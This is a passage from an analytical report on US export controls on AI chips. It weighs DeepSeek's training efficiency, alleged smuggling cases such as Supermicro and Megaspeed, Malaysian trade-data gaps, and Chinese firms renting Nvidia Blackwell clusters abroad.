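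However, Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later testing at full scale. Among techniques that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the number of operations used rose about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend holds, the typical new technique in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. A developer that has the technique still needs enough chips for the full training run to produce a model.

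The argument that cheap training makes export controls futile wrongly assumes a fixed performance target. A restricted developer can reach a level of performance that once required far more compute, but by then developers with more compute may have built better models.

### The case that more chips still win

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), which predates V3, models the effects of cheaper training. In the model, hardware prices determine how many operations a developer can buy with a given budget, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations yield. When hardware gets cheaper or algorithms improve, developers with small budgets can reach performance levels they couldn't afford before (the access effect), and developers with large budgets can also reach new levels (the performance effect). As long as both groups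 get the same improvements, the developers with large budgets stay ahead.

CSIS quotes estimates from Epoch AI that algorithms improve threefold and compute grows 4.6-fold each year. These rates can be used to work out how a restriction would affect a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute.

- If both keep growing at those rates, the follower's effective compute rises 13.8-fold a year, and it reaches the leader's present level in under 11 months.
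- If a restriction freezes the follower's compute, only better algorithms help it, and reaching the same level takes 2.1 years.
- After a year of that freeze, the leader has 46 times the follower's compute. The follower then needs another 3.5 years to reach the level the leader has by that time.

These are illustrations, and real developers don't follow smooth curves. But they show that a restricted developer can produce a strong model even while its delay behind the leader grows. They also show that the delay keeps growing only if the restriction stops growth in the follower's compute. If the follower's compute is cut once and then grows at the leader's pace, the cut only adds a fixed lag.

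Amodei made the same argument about DeepSeek. He argued that companies spend any savings on training better models, so cheaper training doesn't reduce their demand for chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He wrote that a company might hide purchases worth $1 billion but could hardly hide $100 billion. Amodei had a commercial interest in this argument, because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and benefits from controls on Chinese developers. He had also called for stronger controls a few weeks earlier.

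Amodei also claimed that V3 was at best on the existing cost trend. He guessed that the cost of a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year, and he described V3 as close to US models that were 7 to 10 months older. Over that period, the trend alone would make a model 2.2 to 3.2 times cheaper. He allowed another factor of two because he considered V3 worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so V3 would be on trend if it were 4.5 to 6.3 times cheaper than Sonnet. If Sonnet cost $30 million to train, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, which is within that range.

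The result depends heavily on Amodei's judgements. Anthropic hasn't published Sonnet's exact cost. If it was $50 million, V3 would be 9 times cheaper and well ahead of the trend. V3 would also be ahead at $30 million if the two models were equally good, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* called them comparable. Even on the reading most favourable to DeepSeek, V3 was ahead by a factor of perhaps two to four, or about a year of ordinary progress at most.

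The general trend toward cheaper training is well supported and began before the controls. Pilz and colleagues note that the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

Amodei's claim that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained than US AI companies" is less well supported. He based it on the 50,000 Hopper chips DeepSeek supposedly had, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major US companies had. Measured in H100 equivalents, the difference was larger. CSIS reported in March 2025 that xAI's Colossus, then the largest AI cluster, had 200,000 H100s, or about eight times the computing power of DeepSeek's supposed 50,000 Hoppers.

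Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the most important efficiency gains help large developers more than small ones. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Most of the smaller improvements they tested gave about the same benefit at every scale. Their experiments used tiny models, of up to 29 million parameters, and did not cover DeepSeek's methods, so they offer only general support for the argument that efficiency gains favor large developers.

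American companies also benefit more from the exchange of ideas. DeepSeek published its methods, and US developers can use them on much larger clusters. According to CSIS, US companies were already using some of DeepSeek's innovations but had kept them secret.

Pilz and colleagues identified an important exception for tasks with a performance ceiling, where extra compute eventually stops helping and followers catch up. For example, a model that reads handwritten digits with 99% accuracy can't be improved much. If the uses that worry US officials have such ceilings, a lead at the frontier may provide very little protection.

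### Did scarcity produce the efficiency?

A stronger criticism is that the controls backfired. Angela Zhang, a law professor quoted by CSIS, called China's gains in efficiency "a direct response to the escalating export restrictions". *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the controls as a "selection pressure", and *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) treats them as a market incentive that other countries could imitate in milder form. Sheehan, in the joint interview with Winter-Levy, also called the efficiency gains a likely knock-on effect of the controls. None of these sources tested whether the controls caused the gains.

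The controls shaped some of DeepSeek's engineering because the company had to work around the H800's slower links between chips. Much of this work recovered speed that an H100 would have provided from the start. Other efficiency gains, such as those from the mixture-of-experts design and a method that cuts the memory needed for long conversations by about 93%, are useful on any chip.

DeepSeek's frugality also predates the controls. When High-Flyer built its A100 cluster in 2021, it chose the cheaper plug-in version of the chip, which ran at about 83% of the speed of Nvidia's standard system for 60% of the price per server. An and colleagues report that the cluster cost half as much as a standard one and used 40% less energy. The engineers wrote their own communication software to make up for the slower links between chips. They later did much the same with the H800, but in 2021 they could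 have bought the faster system and chose the slower one to save money.

Companies with plenty of chips were also becoming more efficient. Patel and colleagues point out that Google released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1, and that it beat R1 on the three benchmarks Google reported.

The broadest statistical evidence comes from Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI preprints for six topics related to saving compute, such as compressing models and running them on phones. After the third quarter of 2022, the number of Chinese contributions on these topics rose relative to American ones. Jin and colleagues present this as an association, which is hard to interpret because they counted contributions rather than each topic's share of a country's research, and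 China's AI research as a whole was growing faster than America's. Their sample also starts in 2022, and the three quarters before the controls are too few to establish an earlier trend.

Better evidence would show that Chinese developers' efficiency improved faster after the controls than before, and faster than that of developers elsewhere. Comparing companies within China would also help, because if scarcity drives efficiency, those that rented plenty of chips abroad should have improved their efficiency less than those that couldn't. Records of why particular projects began would help too. Low prices for Chinese models are poor evidence, since a company can also charge less by accepting lower profits. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* attributes the low prices to hardware constraints, but Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek was selling access to its models at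 cost.

Even if scarcity spurred some of these improvements, the controls would have backfired only if the improvements helped DeepSeek more than the missing chips would have, and rivals with more chips couldn't copy them. DeepSeek published its methods, which made them available to those rivals. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been.

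## Court cases and reports of restricted chips reaching China

A developer that can afford the chips it wants but can't buy them has a reason to turn to smugglers. US officials have suspected DeepSeek of doing so since early 2025, and prosecutors have charged several people with shipping Nvidia's chips to China. The best evidence in such cases is a conviction or guilty plea, since an indictment only sets out what prosecutors believe they can prove. Contracts and trade records can show that goods moved, but often not who ended up with them. Most of what the public has heard about DeepSeek's chips comes from unnamed officials and industry sources, whose claims outsiders can't check.

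### The allegations about DeepSeek

Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, US officials began looking into whether it had bought restricted chips through intermediaries in Singapore. A month later, Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to suppliers about who would use the servers they ordered. Local media linked the case to DeepSeek. Singapore's law minister said the servers had gone to Malaysia, but the government did not know for certain whether they had stayed there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling to China, lists alleged cases involving about 5,600 H100s under one defendant's name and 10,000 under Aperia, the cloud company of the other two. Because the charge is deceiving suppliers, a conviction would not establish that DeepSeek received any of the servers.

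In June 2025 an unnamed senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade US export controls. The official said DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s, but declined to say whether the shell companies had succeeded. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. V3's engineering supports Nvidia's account of the cluster used to train V3, but it isn't evidence about any other chips DeepSeek owned.

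In December 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. The report relied on six unnamed people, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*. They said the chips had first gone lawfully to data centres in other countries, and that dealers had then dismantled the servers and moved them to China. Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had no evidence of such "phantom data centres" but followed up on any report of smuggling. The Decoder also gives two reasons DeepSeek might want Blackwells. They have hardware that speeds up sparse attention, a technique DeepSeek uses to cut running costs, and the company had reportedly struggled with Huawei's chips.

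Two months later, an unnamed senior Trump administration official confirmed the central claim, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwells (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official thought the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia and expected the company to remove technical traces of them before releasing the model. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek and the Commerce Department did not respond. The Chinese embassy criticised US export controls in general terms.

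A senior official may have seen intelligence that journalists' industry contacts have not. But the February statement may not be independent of the December report, because the official could have relied on The Information's sources or been one of them.

When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it did not name the chips it had used for training. A company would have reason to withhold this information whether it had smuggled the chips or had rented them abroad and wanted to protect its supplier.

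### Traces in V4's parameters

Better evidence came from the parameters DeepSeek had published. Before training begins, software fills a model with pseudo-random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The exact pattern depends partly on the chip, including its number of processor cores, and training doesn't erase it completely. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs released *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which describes recovering these remnants and searching about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that would reproduce them. The remnants in V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, matched the B200 or B300. Those in V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300, which are also Blackwell chips but have a few more active cores.

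The matches are very unlikely to be coincidence. In a search that large, the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above the noise. The researchers linked six models from four Chinese developers to Blackwells, and the best match for each was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above the noise. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

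The match identifies the chip that generated the model's starting numbers, not necessarily the chips that trained it, though developers normally use the same cluster for both. Specially configured AMD chips, which the United States also restricts, could leave the same pattern. Unemployment Labs ruled that out for V4-Flash and considered it very unlikely for V4-Pro.

No one can tell from the parameters where the chips were. Their location is legally crucial because, until November 2026, DeepSeek could have rented Blackwells in another country without breaking US rules.

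The hardware also only partly fits the smuggling account. The Information's sources described servers with eight chips each, the usual format for the B200 and B300. Manufacturers mostly sell the GB200 and GB300 in racks of 72, which are far harder to move and install discreetly. The December report is therefore consistent with the result for V4-Flash but not with the one for V4-Pro. DeepSeek may also have obtained some racks, or it may have trained V4-Pro, the larger model, in someone else's data centre.

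Nobody has published a shipping document, serial number or photograph showing that a Blackwell chip was in a DeepSeek building, and US prosecutors have not charged the company. DeepSeek very likely had access to Blackwells when it made V4, but the claim that it had them inside China still depends on anonymous sources whose evidence is not public.

### The Supermicro prosecution

The largest criminal case concerns Supermicro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, one of its founders, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. They also charged a sales manager in the company's Taiwan office and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. According to the indictment, the scheme began around October 2023 and used a front company as the official buyer. Prosecutors allege that Sun helped set up dummy servers for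 a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, after the real ones had gone to China.

The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers sold to the front company, and prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million of it to China, in April and May 2025. But they also allege that the front company could not have used so many servers and that brokers diverted most of them to China. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth arrived.

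Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to smuggle goods out of the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't show how many servers reached China or who used them there. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026), a news article reposted on a discussion forum, reports that the court has moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro. The company has said the case has not affected its operations, and it has cut ties with all three defendants.

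The evidence that chips reached China is firmer in a much smaller case, the prosecution of Hao Global, a Texas company. Epoch AI believes that 1,776 H100s arrived, citing the plea deal.

Journalists have also found restricted chips on sale in China. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth between April and July 2025, while Nvidia could not sell the H20 there. It described the B200 as the most sought-after and most widely available chip. Epoch AI warns that some of these chips may have come from the Supermicro servers, so adding the two amounts could count the same goods twice.

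Trade and procurement documents confirm that restricted chips have reached China, but only in very small quantities. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in six months. These are minimum figures because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly name.

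### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. It imported at least 136,000 of them between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, at a cost of $4.6 billion or more, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI quotes. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found servers with the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. Epoch AI believes most of the missing 50,000 were B200s, and so estimates their combined computing power as equivalent to roughly 111,000 H100s.

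Some of the missing chips could have been in transit, in storage or at sites that Nvidia hadn't catalogued, and Megaspeed could lawfully have sold others to companies outside China. Delivery records and serial numbers would help establish where they went. Epoch AI gave the discrepancy less weight than an indictment, and its calculation allows that none of the missing chips may have reached China. Megaspeed has said it complies with US export controls.

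C4ADS found that Megaspeed has a complicated ownership structure and that some of its owners may have ties to China. If a Chinese parent company controlled Megaspeed, the sales would have needed US licences even if every chip had stayed in Malaysia.

The Commerce Department opened an export-control inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, as the two departments confirmed in a joint statement on 17 November 2026. They have announced no charges. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* also reports that Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and complained that it had received "limited information or assistance".

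On 3 December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling, the sales to Megaspeed and an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang acknowledged smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips to China. He said the diversion happens further down the supply chain, after Nvidia has sold its chips to computer makers. He told senators that, to the best of his belief, Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them, and that it was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed.

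Huang's admission carries weight because Nvidia has a commercial interest in playing smuggling down, but he gave no quantity and named no Chinese developer. A Justice Department official told *Newsweek* the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, which leaves open what Megaspeed did. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the letters that Commerce sent Nvidia about Megaspeed. These could show how much Nvidia knew. The committee has also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

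### The mismatch in Malaysia's trade data

Researchers can use trade statistics to look for smuggling without relying on witnesses. When goods move between two countries, the exports recorded by one should roughly match the imports recorded by the other. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, published by Epoch AI in September 2026, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

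The $3.2 billion gap could arise if exporters misled Malaysian customs about the goods or their destination and importers then declared the goods truthfully in China. Importers would have little reason to lie, since China does not ban the sale of chips that the United States restricts.

Malaysian customs has caught exporters misdescribing such goods. In June 2026 it seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport that were declared as "computer components" and worth S$16.7 million, or about US$13 million (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). In October it intercepted servers worth US$12.2 million that were declared as electric components (Associated Press, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Both shipments were bound for elsewhere in Asia, but officials did not name the destinations. About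 250 shipments of that size would fill the gap in the trade data.

Differences in how China and Malaysia record trade could explain some or all of the sixfold gap between their figures. Chinese customs generally records imports by the country where they were made, while an exporting country records the destination known when the goods leave. If a Malaysian factory sells servers to a dealer in Hong Kong who sells them on to Shenzhen, China may record an import from Malaysia and Malaysia an export to Hong Kong. The two countries may also classify the same equipment differently, for example as servers in one and computer parts in the other. Goods that only pass through a Malaysian free-trade zone may not appear in Malaysia's export figures. Freight, insurance and shipments that cross the new year also cause discrepancies, but rarely one this large.

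Even the servers that smugglers hid from Malaysian customs may not have contained restricted chips. Some may have contained H20s, which Nvidia could sell in China without a licence until April 2025.

More detailed figures could help distinguish between these explanations. Bookkeeping differences should affect laptops as well as servers, and they should not grow suddenly when the US tightens its rules. A gap that appeared only in expensive servers and widened after each new restriction would be much harder to explain innocently. Malaysia may also produce better evidence, since a deputy minister told parliament in November 2026 that the government would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

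For now, Juniewicz is about right to describe the data as "consistent with" smuggling. The gap can't be added to the Supermicro or Megaspeed totals because some of the same servers could be in all three.

### From smuggled chips to a training cluster

DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, equal to 2,048 H100 equivalents (H100e). The table below shows the chips in each case as a multiple of that number. The figure for Supermicro's $510 million of servers assumes they had the same mix of chips as the rest of the servers.

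| Chips | Best public evidence | H100e | Clusters the size of V3's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | Plea deal | 1,776 | 0.9 |
| Singapore fraud case | Criminal charges | 15,600 | 8 |
| Supermicro, explicitly traced to China | Indictment, one guilty plea | 29,000 | 14 |
| Supermicro, all servers | Indictment, one guilty plea | 141,000 | 69 |
| Megaspeed, not located | Press investigation | 111,000 | 54 |

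Even the case with the firmest evidence that chips reached China involved almost enough computing power to train DeepSeek-V3. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in all the diversion cases that Epoch AI catalogued. The evidence for smuggling on a very large scale therefore depends heavily on one unfinished prosecution and one investigation that has not led to charges.

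Thousands of chips scattered across China are much less useful for training than the same number in one building. A training cluster needs matching chips, fast links between them, and enough spare parts to keep it running. Smugglers often sell in smaller lots. One vendor told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, though another described a single order of 2,000. Large orders also attract attention, and one for about 2,400 chips led Nvidia to send staff to inspect the installation. AI developers also have to compete with other customers for smuggled chips, such as the electrical appliance company that placed that order.

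Money is a smaller obstacle. Unemployment Labs estimated that training V4-Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months, if DeepSeek used the same type of chip that generated the model's initial weights. At the roughly $70,000 per chip that the researchers assumed, the chips would cost $140 million to $175 million. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which would raise the total to between $210 million and $350 million. DeepSeek could probably afford that for an important model, since SemiAnalysis believes it has spent over $500 million on hardware.

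The supply of restricted chips would run short for a Chinese developer trying to match the largest American clusters. xAI's Colossus already had about 200,000 H100e in March 2025, in a mix of H100s and H200s. Even if every chip in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases had reached China, one developer would have needed about four-fifths of their combined computing power to equal Colossus.

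## Reported rentals of Nvidia chips outside China

Smuggled chips are often sold in small lots, and ChinaTalk expects Nvidia to refuse to service large clusters built from them. A company that rents chips abroad gets a working cluster that the owner maintains, and such rentals were usually lawful until November 2026. Reporters have documented the contracts and hardware in these deals much better than what customers used the chips for.

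### Why renting was lawful

In a typical deal, a non-Chinese company bought the chips, installed them outside China and kept ownership, while the Chinese customer paid for a service. US rules covered the sale of the chips but not the service. BIS could have restricted the service by attaching conditions to export licences, as Tan notes, but it had not. Nvidia presented this as the intended result, saying that "the export rules allow clouds to be built and operated outside controlled countries" (quoted in Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*).

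The host countries mostly allowed these rentals too. Malaysia's trade ministry said in June 2025 that Malaysian law did not classify servers with Nvidia chips as controlled goods and that data centres could make their own commercial decisions, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The ministry added that circumventing export controls was illegal.

A deal could still break US rules if the buyer of the chips had a Chinese parent company, if someone later moved the chips to China, or if the exporter knew of a prohibited use. The rules allowed large American companies to take part. The Information reported that Google, Microsoft and many smaller cloud companies in the United States, Europe and Asia were offering Chinese companies Nvidia servers in data centres outside China.

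Chinese public bodies were also interested, and the tender documents they use to invite bids are one source of evidence for this. Tan counts at least eleven state-linked entities that sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries. A tender shows what a buyer wanted, but not whether it got the chips or how it used them.

### INF Tech and a worked example

In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, had gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta. According to Tom's Hardware (*Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*), the Californian server maker Aivres sold 32 racks of GB200s, with 72 chips each (2,304 in total), to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. Aivres had found INF Tech as a customer for Indosat before the sale.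 Lawyers considered the deal legal, and INF Tech said it did no military research.

At 2.3 H100e per chip, the cluster supplies about 5,300 H100e. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million H800 hours, and an H800 counts as one H100e, so a run of that size would take:

2,788,000 ÷ 5,300 ≈ 526 hours, or 22 days

A run a hundred times larger, of about 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, would take six years. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses a slightly higher ratio, 2.5 H100e per chip, which lowers the two results to 20 days and five and a half years. Both calculations assume that the chips run as close to their peak speed as DeepSeek's did. The chips might run closer to it, because a GB200 rack has fast links between all 72 chips, while DeepSeek's servers had fast links between only eight.

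Tan argues that 2,300 Blackwells are enough to fine-tune frontier models but "orders of magnitude fewer" than a company needs to train new ones. That is a fair comparison with the largest American clusters, but Tan understates what a Chinese developer could do with 2,300 Blackwells. Based on an estimate of 7.9 million H800 hours to pre-train a model like DeepSeek's V4-Pro, INF Tech's cluster could do it in about two months. Unemployment Labs independently estimated a similar number of chips for V4-Pro.

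INF Tech's stated purpose suggests smaller-scale training, for specialised financial and scientific systems. The case still matters because a little-known start-up rented enough compute to train a model comparable to DeepSeek's.

### Tencent's Japanese supplier

The *Financial Times*, as quoted by Wccftech, reported that the Japanese company Datasection had won contracts worth over $1.2 billion from one customer for "a significant portion" of its 15,000 Blackwell chips. Unnamed people identified the customer as Tencent. Tan is more definite than the original report, describing Tencent's deal as $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s.

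DIGITIMES reported that Datasection had bought 5,000 B200s and was installing 10,000 B300s in Sydney. Together they amount to about 35,500 H100 equivalents, which is the upper limit for Tencent's share.

Datasection describes the customer only as one of the world's largest cloud service providers. According to w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*, the company's accounts show that nearly all its AI infrastructure revenue in the year to March 2026, about ¥30.5 billion, came through a Tokyo intermediary called NauNau Japan. The accounts confirm the *Financial Times*' report that a large customer was paying through a third party, but they do not confirm that the customer was Tencent.

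The OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025), an entry in an AI incident database, notes that the arrangement did not violate the rules then in force. None of these reports states what Tencent wanted the chips for. It could have trained models on them, run its own services or rented them to cloud customers.

### ByteDance in Malaysia

In March 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was working with the Southeast Asian company Aolani Cloud on a larger cluster in Malaysia. They planned to install about 500 Blackwell systems, containing roughly 36,000 B200 chips in total. The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion, while Aolani was then operating only about $100 million worth.

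Tom's Hardware reported in *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* that Nvidia had no objection to the deal and considered it lawful. ByteDance intended to use the chips for research and development outside China and to meet demand from customers worldwide. Those uses cover both training and inference. The report described a plan, so it isn't evidence that ByteDance had trained anything on the cluster.

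ByteDance also uses a cluster that Oracle, the American cloud company, runs in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. SemiAnalysis has described ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer. The Johor cluster may be far bigger than Aolani's, but its size is uncertain, and ChinaTalk called it the biggest variable in its estimate of China's rented compute. The Oracle deal is evidence that ByteDance has access to chips on a very large scale, but it doesn't show how ByteDance divides them between training and serving users.

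### Alibaba and the Megaspeed contracts

Alibaba rented chips from Megaspeed, the Singapore company that US prosecutors are investigating. On 18 November 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor built by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. The newspaper cited five people, according to *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two people said that Alibaba would commit to being a customer, Megaspeed would use that commitment to raise money and buy chips, and Alibaba and its own customers would then use the chips remotely.

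Other evidence supports parts of this account. Malaysia's trade ministry has said that Speedmatrix imports its own servers and chips for use in rented data centres (Tan Ai Leng, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*, 2026). Internal Megaspeed records obtained by Reuters include a seven-year, $897 million agreement for 96 megawatts of capacity at a YTL company. YTL Power has denied helping China obtain Nvidia chips and says it complies with Malaysian law and US trade controls (SoyaCincau, *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs*, 2026).

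*Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (The Straits Times, 2026) carries Reuters' summary of the records. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, appears repeatedly as a customer. In March 2025 Megaspeed recorded refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems, about $3.45 million per unit in both cases. Speedmatrix later paid Aivres, which supplied INF Tech's racks, $3.2 million each for 249 GB300 modules. If the earlier units were also racks, Alibaba's deposits covered roughly the full price of the hardware.

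Some of Megaspeed's purchases match Alibaba's contracts. In a supplementary agreement worth $1.1 billion, Apex was to receive another 44,820 petaflops of capacity by the end of February 2026. (A petaflop here is a thousand trillion operations per second.) Megaspeed bought 249 racks of 72 GB300s, which provide exactly that capacity at 180 petaflops per rack in 16-bit precision. It also bought 2,248 servers with H200s, and another Apex agreement covers 2,248 computing modules. Two exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence and suggest that Megaspeed bought this equipment to serve Alibaba. At eight H200s per server, the two purchases contain about 36,000 chips, or 61,000 H100e.

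Reuters could not establish which transactions in the Megaspeed records went ahead or who used the chips. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) notes that the records do not show whether Chinese companies used the chips remotely. The records also don't show hardware reaching China, though two of the *New York Times*' sources said smugglers had sometimes taken chips meant for such data centres to China.

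The legal position is less clear than in INF Tech's case. Rules introduced in 2023 were meant to curb shipments of restricted chips acquired on behalf of Chinese companies, and a customer that pays for most of the hardware in advance looks less like an ordinary renter. The US government blacklisted Apex and Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, citing the risk of diversion. Alibaba disputes Apex's listing and says the company never diverted chips in breach of US restrictions.

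### Moonshot's search for compute

Officials made their most direct claim about training in the case of Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models. Ferreira (2026) reports in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* that the US government said in July 2026 that the company had bought Blackwell systems and had also rented time on foreign clouds to help train its models. The statement does not establish how much of the training took place abroad.

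In early November, Moonshot was looking for Nvidia chips at smaller European cloud companies, according to Hess (2026), *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that Moonshot mainly wanted capacity for inference but also asked about training clusters.

Moonshot also had a $150 million deal to use Blackwells in Indonesia, but dropped it after the United States announced its remote-access rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The number of chips isn't public, but the price gives a rough idea of the amount of compute. In November 2026 a B300 cost $7.19 an hour to rent, according to an index quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*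 (2026). At that price, $150 million would buy about 21 million chip-hours, equivalent to 18 runs the size of V3. A long contract would probably have cost less per hour and bought more. Moonshot expects longer gaps between its major releases if it loses all overseas access.

Documents obtained by Bloomberg record a separate Moonshot deal to rent 32 Nvidia B300 servers inside China (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). At the usual eight chips per server, that is only 256 B300s. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are genuine, the legal argument for overseas rentals would not cover this deal, because the United States did not allow anyone to ship those chips to China.

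### How large a run the rented chips could support

The table below shows how long the chips in each case would take to complete the hundredfold V3 run if all of them worked on it. That would be difficult where the chips are in different cities.

| Customer | Supplier and place | H100e | Time for 100 × V3 | Reported or likely use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indosat, Jakarta | 5,300 | 6 years | Smaller-scale training |
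| Tencent | Datasection, Japan and Australia | Up to 35,500 | 11 months or more | Not stated |
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia (planned) | 83,000 | 5 months | Research and serving customers |
| ByteDance | Oracle, Johor | Uncertain | Uncertain | Not stated |
| Alibaba | Megaspeed, mainly Malaysia | 61,000 in matching orders | 6 months | Own use and cloud customers |
| Moonshot | Foreign clouds | Not public | Unknown | Training, according to US officials |

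The two clusters known to exceed 60,000 H100e could finish such a run in a practical length of time. ByteDance and Alibaba may not have used them that way, since both also need many chips to serve customers.

### Distance and training

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies probably can't use rented chips for large-scale training "due to latency requirements" (limits on the delay before a message reaches its destination). A reader commented on the article that the delay between China and a foreign data centre should not prevent training, and that Chinese restrictions on exporting user data were probably a bigger obstacle.

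Controlling a data centre from abroad doesn't slow training once the training data and code are stored there, because the chips exchange results with one another and not with the engineers' office. A command from Beijing may take a fraction of a second longer to reach Malaysia, but the training program keeps running in the meantime.

Delays between the chips can slow training. Traffic between servers was a serious obstacle for V3 even though all its servers were in one cluster. Splitting the same run between Osaka and Sydney would make the chips wait far longer. Developers can train copies of a model at different sites and combine them less often, but this usually makes training somewhat less efficient. ChinaTalk's argument therefore makes sense for a run spread over many data centres, but not for one that fits in a single overseas cluster.

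The best evidence of such rentals comes from *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025). It reports that in March 2025 four engineers from a Chinese developer flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where the company had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips. Their suitcases held 60 hard drives with a total of 80 terabytes of training data, which would have taken months to send over the internet. The engineers returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

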